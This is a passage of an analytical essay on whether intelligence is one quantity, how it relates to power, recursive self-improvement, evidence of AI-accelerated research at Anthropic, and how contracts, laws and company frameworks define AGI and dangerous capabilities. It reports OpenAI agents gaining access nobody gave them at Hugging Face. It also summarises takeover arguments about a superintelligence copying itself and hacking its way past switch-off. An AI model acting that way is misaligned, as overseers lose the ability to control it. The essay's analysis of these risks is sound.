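Other uneven skills don't show up in this kind of analysis. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories, and a weakness that every model shares can't produce a correlation. The Claude Opus 4.8 agents were uneven in another way, since they were good at engineering but poor at research. In a 2023 experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it, and evidently couldn't tell what it was unable to do.

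So a general factor is a useful summary of how models differ, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a model is good at any particular thing. The risk argument doesn't need a general factor, because a machine that was superintelligent in Bostrom's sense would be more intelligent than people however the abilities were weighted. His definition leaves open whether those abilities will develop together.

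### People and chimpanzees

The usual argument that intelligence brings power compares people with chimpanzees. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares credit human brains with the abilities that took people to the moon and gave them control over the planet's fate. Chimpanzees are stronger than people for their size, but their survival depends mostly on human decisions about forests and hunting. They can't take part in those decisions or even know that anyone is making them. By the same argument, people might be in the chimpanzees' position if machines became much more intelligent than humans.

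The comparison shows that a difference in mental ability can contribute to an enormous difference in power. But it is a single case, and humans differ from chimpanzees in other ways, including their language, their numbers and the knowledge they inherit. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children did far better at learning from others and working out what others intended. Adults would no doubt have beaten the chimpanzees on every test, but the result suggests that people's advantage begins with learning from one another.

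History also suggests that people's power depends on accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people with brains much like ours lived in small groups without writing or farming. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills died in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people lived on local plants that the explorers didn't know how to prepare safely.

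This weakens the claim that a better brain is enough, but it gives only limited reassurance about machines. Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written, so the models don't have to spend thousands of generations accumulating it. Developers can also run thousands of copies of a model at once and pass what one of them learns to the rest.

### Intelligence in its surroundings

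Chollet had used similar evidence against Good in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always adapted to a situation, so a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not do well. He also thought that most of people's ability lies outside their heads, in language, books, tools and institutions. People with exceptionally high IQs rarely have exceptional power. No person has designed an intelligence greater than their own, and Chollet expected AI too to advance through the work of a whole civilisation, with no single machine getting far ahead of the rest.

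He added that civilisation already improves itself without explosive progress. Scientists build better instruments and computers, which help them do more science, but each discovery tends to be harder than the last. In his view, science has needed exponentially more people and money to keep advancing at a steady pace.

Go is a counterexample to part of Chollet's argument. In 2017, after a few days of playing against itself and without studying any human games, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed the knowledge of Go that people had built up over more than two thousand years. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise it millions of times in simulation. The argument is stronger for activities like medicine or politics, where people have to wait to see what happens.

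In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) propose focusing on power and control instead of intelligence, defining power as the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have far more power than people did ten thousand years ago because they have better technology, though their brains are much the same. AI could add to that power in the same way. A capable system still has to get access, money and authority from somewhere, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people can limit these with audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and emergency stops, as they do for other hazardous technology. They also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations change slowly.

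This focuses attention on something people can control. It works less well when a system can gain access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. But Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, which is the kind of recovery Narayanan and Kapoor are counting on.

### Chances to intervene

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call one version of this view the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. It holds that before a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, let it control the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to terrible weapons and fail to switch it off. People could intervene at each of these steps. Steven Pinker gives a short version of the argument, writing that anyone worried about a doomsday computer has a simple option, "don't build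 one".

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work. A superintelligence is by definition far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, so it could earn money on financial markets, break into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. They have more hope for the first checkpoint, but it requires people to recognise that a system is dangerous before they finish building it, and to agree to stop. They point out that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

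Companies have since shown somewhat more restraint. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that several leading companies supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary slowdown, though the head of chip maker Nvidia and President Trump opposed it. The companies' support does not mean they will slow down.

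The argument against the later checkpoints assumes that the machine has every ability included in the definition of superintelligence. A real machine might be very good at hacking but only average at persuading people. It could then get through some checkpoints and fail at others, which would give people more time to respond.

### When improvement feeds itself

How much time people have depends on whether step 4 of Good's argument is right. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examines a simple model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

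dI/dt = O / R

The left side is the rate at which intelligence grows. O is the effort put into improving the system, and R, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose a machine starts with an intelligence of 100, O always equals its intelligence, and R stays at 10. The machine gains 10 points in the first year and 11 in the second, and reaches about 11,700 after 50 years. If R instead starts at 10 and rises in proportion to intelligence, the machine gains 10 points every year and reaches only 600 after 50 years. Benthall thinks R could well rise, because a system would find the easy improvements first.

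Benthall then considers prediction, which almost any goal requires. A system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't sensibly improve its starting assumptions without evidence, and to get more evidence it has to interact with the outside world. He concludes that a program can't improve its predictions very far just by rewriting itself.

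He admits that this argument isn't decisive. Limits on accuracy and speed are reassuring only if they are low, and he doesn't show that they are anywhere near human level. AI companies also keep supplying their systems with new chips and data, so the systems don't have to improve themselves in isolation.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to quantify the whole process. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or computing power. They argue that Good's premises don't guarantee this, because ideas may get harder to find, or the process may run short of something AI can't supply, such as computing power for experiments. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required increasing research effort.

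They calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since the launch of coding agents. Nine is 60% of 15, so in simplified terms each improvement leads to another about 60% as large. Ten units of progress from outside this feedback loop would lead to 6 more, then 3.6, and so on, for a total of 25 including the original ten. If the figure were 120% instead of 60%, the ten units would lead to 12, then 14.4, and the increases would keep getting larger.

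AI could therefore more than double the pace of progress without starting an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model to make the same point, and adds that AI progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it speed up. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation tentative and think the 9% figure has been rising.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

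Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, describes an index of how much of the company's AI research its own models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. AL4 covered 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

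Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for such measurements. A larger share of the work also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. If AI makes half of a job twelve times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job gets only about 1.8 times faster. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes other measures, such as how research spending divides between equipment and staff.

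Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR reached a different conclusion in November, after eleven weeks with access to the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this figure was uncertain.

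Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that its latest model made them up to twelve times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far, but nobody else can fully check it. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying that the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to say exactly how much. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR takes no payment for such work and that its team partly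 disagreed about the findings.

METR also warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison, and that the benchmarks may exaggerate real improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reads the report as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, fully self-improving AI may be less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion. A strong feedback loop that isn't yet self-sustaining could also double the pace of progress, so the report doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has begun.

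### If intelligence is many things

Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require intelligence to be one quantity. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and only the narrow ones feed back into further AI progress. AI might therefore improve explosively at programming, mathematics and other work that computers can check, but only slowly at running a factory or negotiating a treaty.

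If skills develop separately, this most weakens the idea that a machine ahead of people in one field will soon be ahead in all of them. A machine could take over from people only once it had every skill the takeover required, so the date would depend on the slowest skill to develop. An average score such as Epoch's wouldn't show how far off that date is.

Particular skills could still be dangerous. Attacking a hospital's network, for example, takes programming and persistence, and programming is among the skills most likely to improve in a narrow explosion. A machine that lacks a skill could also pay or deceive a person who has it, or work with other machines that have it.

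## Definitions in contracts, company rules and law

Anyone who drafts a contract or statute about AI has to say which machines it applies to, even if researchers leave open whether intelligence is one thing or many. For several years, a definition of AGI determined how long Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's technology.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft and said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to cover its costs. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

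The contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as the charter.

That wording leaves a lot to argue about. Suppose an economy has 60 clerks who earn $30,000 each and 40 engineers who earn $100,000 each, and a machine outperforms all the clerks but none of the engineers. It outperforms people at 60% of the work if you count workers, but only 31% if you count wages, so whether it is AGI depends on whether "most" refers to workers or wages.

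The companies apparently tried to make the test more exact in 2023. Willison quotes a report by the news site The Information that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the most its earliest investors could receive. The report was based on documents that OpenAI gave investors. The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. A profit figure is easier to check than a claim to outperform humans, but profit also depends on prices, competitors and running costs, so a highly intelligent machine that cost too much to run would fail the test.

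OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025). The agreement announced in October 2025 therefore required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). If the panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would stop receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue and lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 in either case. The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe how they would test a system.

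Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months earlier, as The Decoder pointed out. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) still said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged.

Both changed in April. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies, which is probably right, although the companies have not published the full contract. So OpenAI's proclamation of the AGI era in September does not seem to have changed what either company owed the other.

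### Values in the definition

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that defining AGI involves social, political and ethical choices as well as technical ones, though people often present it as a technical matter. Anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities count and which people to compare the machine with, and no experiment can settle those choices.

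The definitions support this. METR quotes one from 1997, written about international security, that requires systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's charter refers instead to economically valuable work. Under that definition, a machine's failure to look after a child at home might not count against it, because hardly anyone pays parents for that work. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability definition looks more neutral, but they still had to choose a well-educated adult as the standard and give hearing as many points as reasoning.

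Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more people to help decide what kinds of machine intelligence to build. The AGI clause is a good example of why, because two companies agreed privately on what would count as AGI, even though OpenAI's charter promises that AGI will benefit all of humanity.

A definition can involve values and still be useful. Governments make a value judgement when they decide how low a family's income must be to receive help, but whether a family's income is below that limit is a matter of fact. Similarly, the choice of tasks in a definition of AGI depends on what people care about, but whether a machine succeeds at those tasks is a factual question.

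### Europe's test for an AI system

Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators had responded to AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations. The European Union instead chose binding rules, and its AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Under the Act, a company has no duties for software that falls outside the definition of an "AI system".

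*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines an AI system as one that runs on a machine, operates with some autonomy, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, text or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. The system may adapt after its release but doesn't have to, so a language model whose weights stay fixed still qualifies.

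The autonomy requirement excludes very little, because the Act asks only for some independence from human involvement, which even a thermostat has. Whether a system counts as AI depends mostly on whether it can infer. *Recital 12*, an explanatory passage in the Act, calls this capability a key characteristic of AI systems and says the definition should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons" (human beings). This is close to the distinction between a hand-written program and a trained model, but the recital also includes some systems that reason from knowledge people have written down, such as early programs for medical diagnosis.

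The table applies the test to three systems.

| System | Some autonomy? | Infers? | AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet macro that emails customers about unpaid bills | Yes, once someone starts it | No, a person wrote every rule | No |
| Chess engine trained on games against itself | Yes | Yes, it learned how to judge positions | Yes |
| Coding agent built on a language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

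Whether a chess engine counts as an AI system depends on how it works. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (February 2025) treat a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions with a fixed formula as a classical heuristic system, one that relies on rules of thumb. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines defining Artificial Intelligence systems* lists such systems among the exclusions, along with basic data processing and simple prediction. Deep Blue would therefore probably fall outside the definition, but a much weaker engine that had learned from games would fall inside it.

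The guidelines also exclude some uses of linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, while acknowledging that it involves inference. Lawyers writing in Data Protection Report (2025) complained that the examples lack "an obvious underlying logic" and magnify contradictions already in the recital. The European Commission formally issued the guidelines in July 2025. They are not binding and warn against applying the definition mechanically.

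These odd results matter less than they might, because the heaviest duties depend on what people use a system for. A company that uses AI to choose between job applicants has many obligations, while the maker of a chess engine has almost none.

### Counting operations

Legislators have mostly identified the most powerful models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set the threshold at 10^26. California's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

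A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, without deciding whether the model will be intelligent. Training a language model takes about six operations per fragment of text for each of the model's adjustable numbers. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, trained on 10 trillion fragments, therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold. Doubling the amount of text raises the total to about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

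But training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations, and they can train a small model on the answers of a large one. Improving the software around a model, called a harness, can also make it more capable without further training. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games with one harness than with another.

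The Californian law also applies whether or not a machine can mean harm. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage, if the model acted in one of several ways. These include evading the control of its developer or user, and doing something without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. Searle thought a machine could not have real malice, but a prosecutor applying this definition wouldn't have to prove malice.

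### Thresholds for what a model can do

AI companies' safety rules are closer to what people worry about, because they set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

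In cybersecurity, a model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a broad goal. The framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cybersecurity abilities. The Critical label, though much less famous than AGI, therefore changed who could use the model for what. OpenAI also proclaimed the AGI era that month, with no apparent effect on its contract with Microsoft.

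Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also sets capability thresholds, and their wording can matter a lot. In June 2026, *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not reached the policy's second threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns novel weapons. A model that helped experts make a known pathogen could be very dangerous and remain below that threshold.

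Both companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, much as OpenAI alone could once declare AGI. They have a commercial interest in the answer, although OpenAI's decision on Astra went against its own. They can also change what they have to do when a model crosses a threshold, and even a precise threshold does little if nobody has to act on it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

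### Superintelligence in a petition and an accord

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This definition is close to Bostrom's but explicitly requires the machine to beat the best person at each task.

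This definition describes the fear clearly enough, but it is hard to use as the basis for a ban on development, because nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist yet. A regulator would have to stop the work at some earlier sign, such as a large training run or a model that could do most AI research by itself. The signatories could accept this, since they were asking for a law rather than drafting one, but legislators would need a second definition to specify that sign.

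President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The press accounts do not appear to quote a definition of superintelligence, so it is unclear whether the Accord contains one. It could work without one if the controls apply to everything a company builds. If they apply only to superintelligent systems, each company could say that it has none, and because the Accord is voluntary, a court could not decide whether that was true.

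### Misses and false alarms

Every one of these rules could miss a dangerous system or apply to a harmless one.

| Rule | A dangerous system it could miss | A harmless system it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in a contract | One that designs pathogens but does little paid work | One that does most office work under close supervision |
| EU definition of an AI system | Hand-written trading code like Knight Capital's | A trained chess engine |
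| Training compute | A small model specialised in designing viruses | A huge model that learned little from poor data |
| Company capability thresholds | A chatbot skilled at talking people into violence, because OpenAI's three areas leave out persuasion | A model that finds software flaws only for the people who repair them |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | An expert hacker that is bad at most other things | One that outperforms everyone and reliably does what people mean |
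| White House Accord | A model from a company that didn't sign | A signatory's spam filter, if the controls cover all its systems |

The mistakes differ in how much harm they can do. A chess company that wrongly thinks it has duties under the AI Act might waste money on lawyers, while a virus-designing model that nobody examined could contribute to a pandemic. This difference is a reason to set thresholds low, but a regulator with limited staff would then have to spend time on many models that pose little risk.

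Legislators can also combine a simple test with human judgement. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can decide that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not. The Commission then has to find out what the model can do, which takes expert staff and access to the model.
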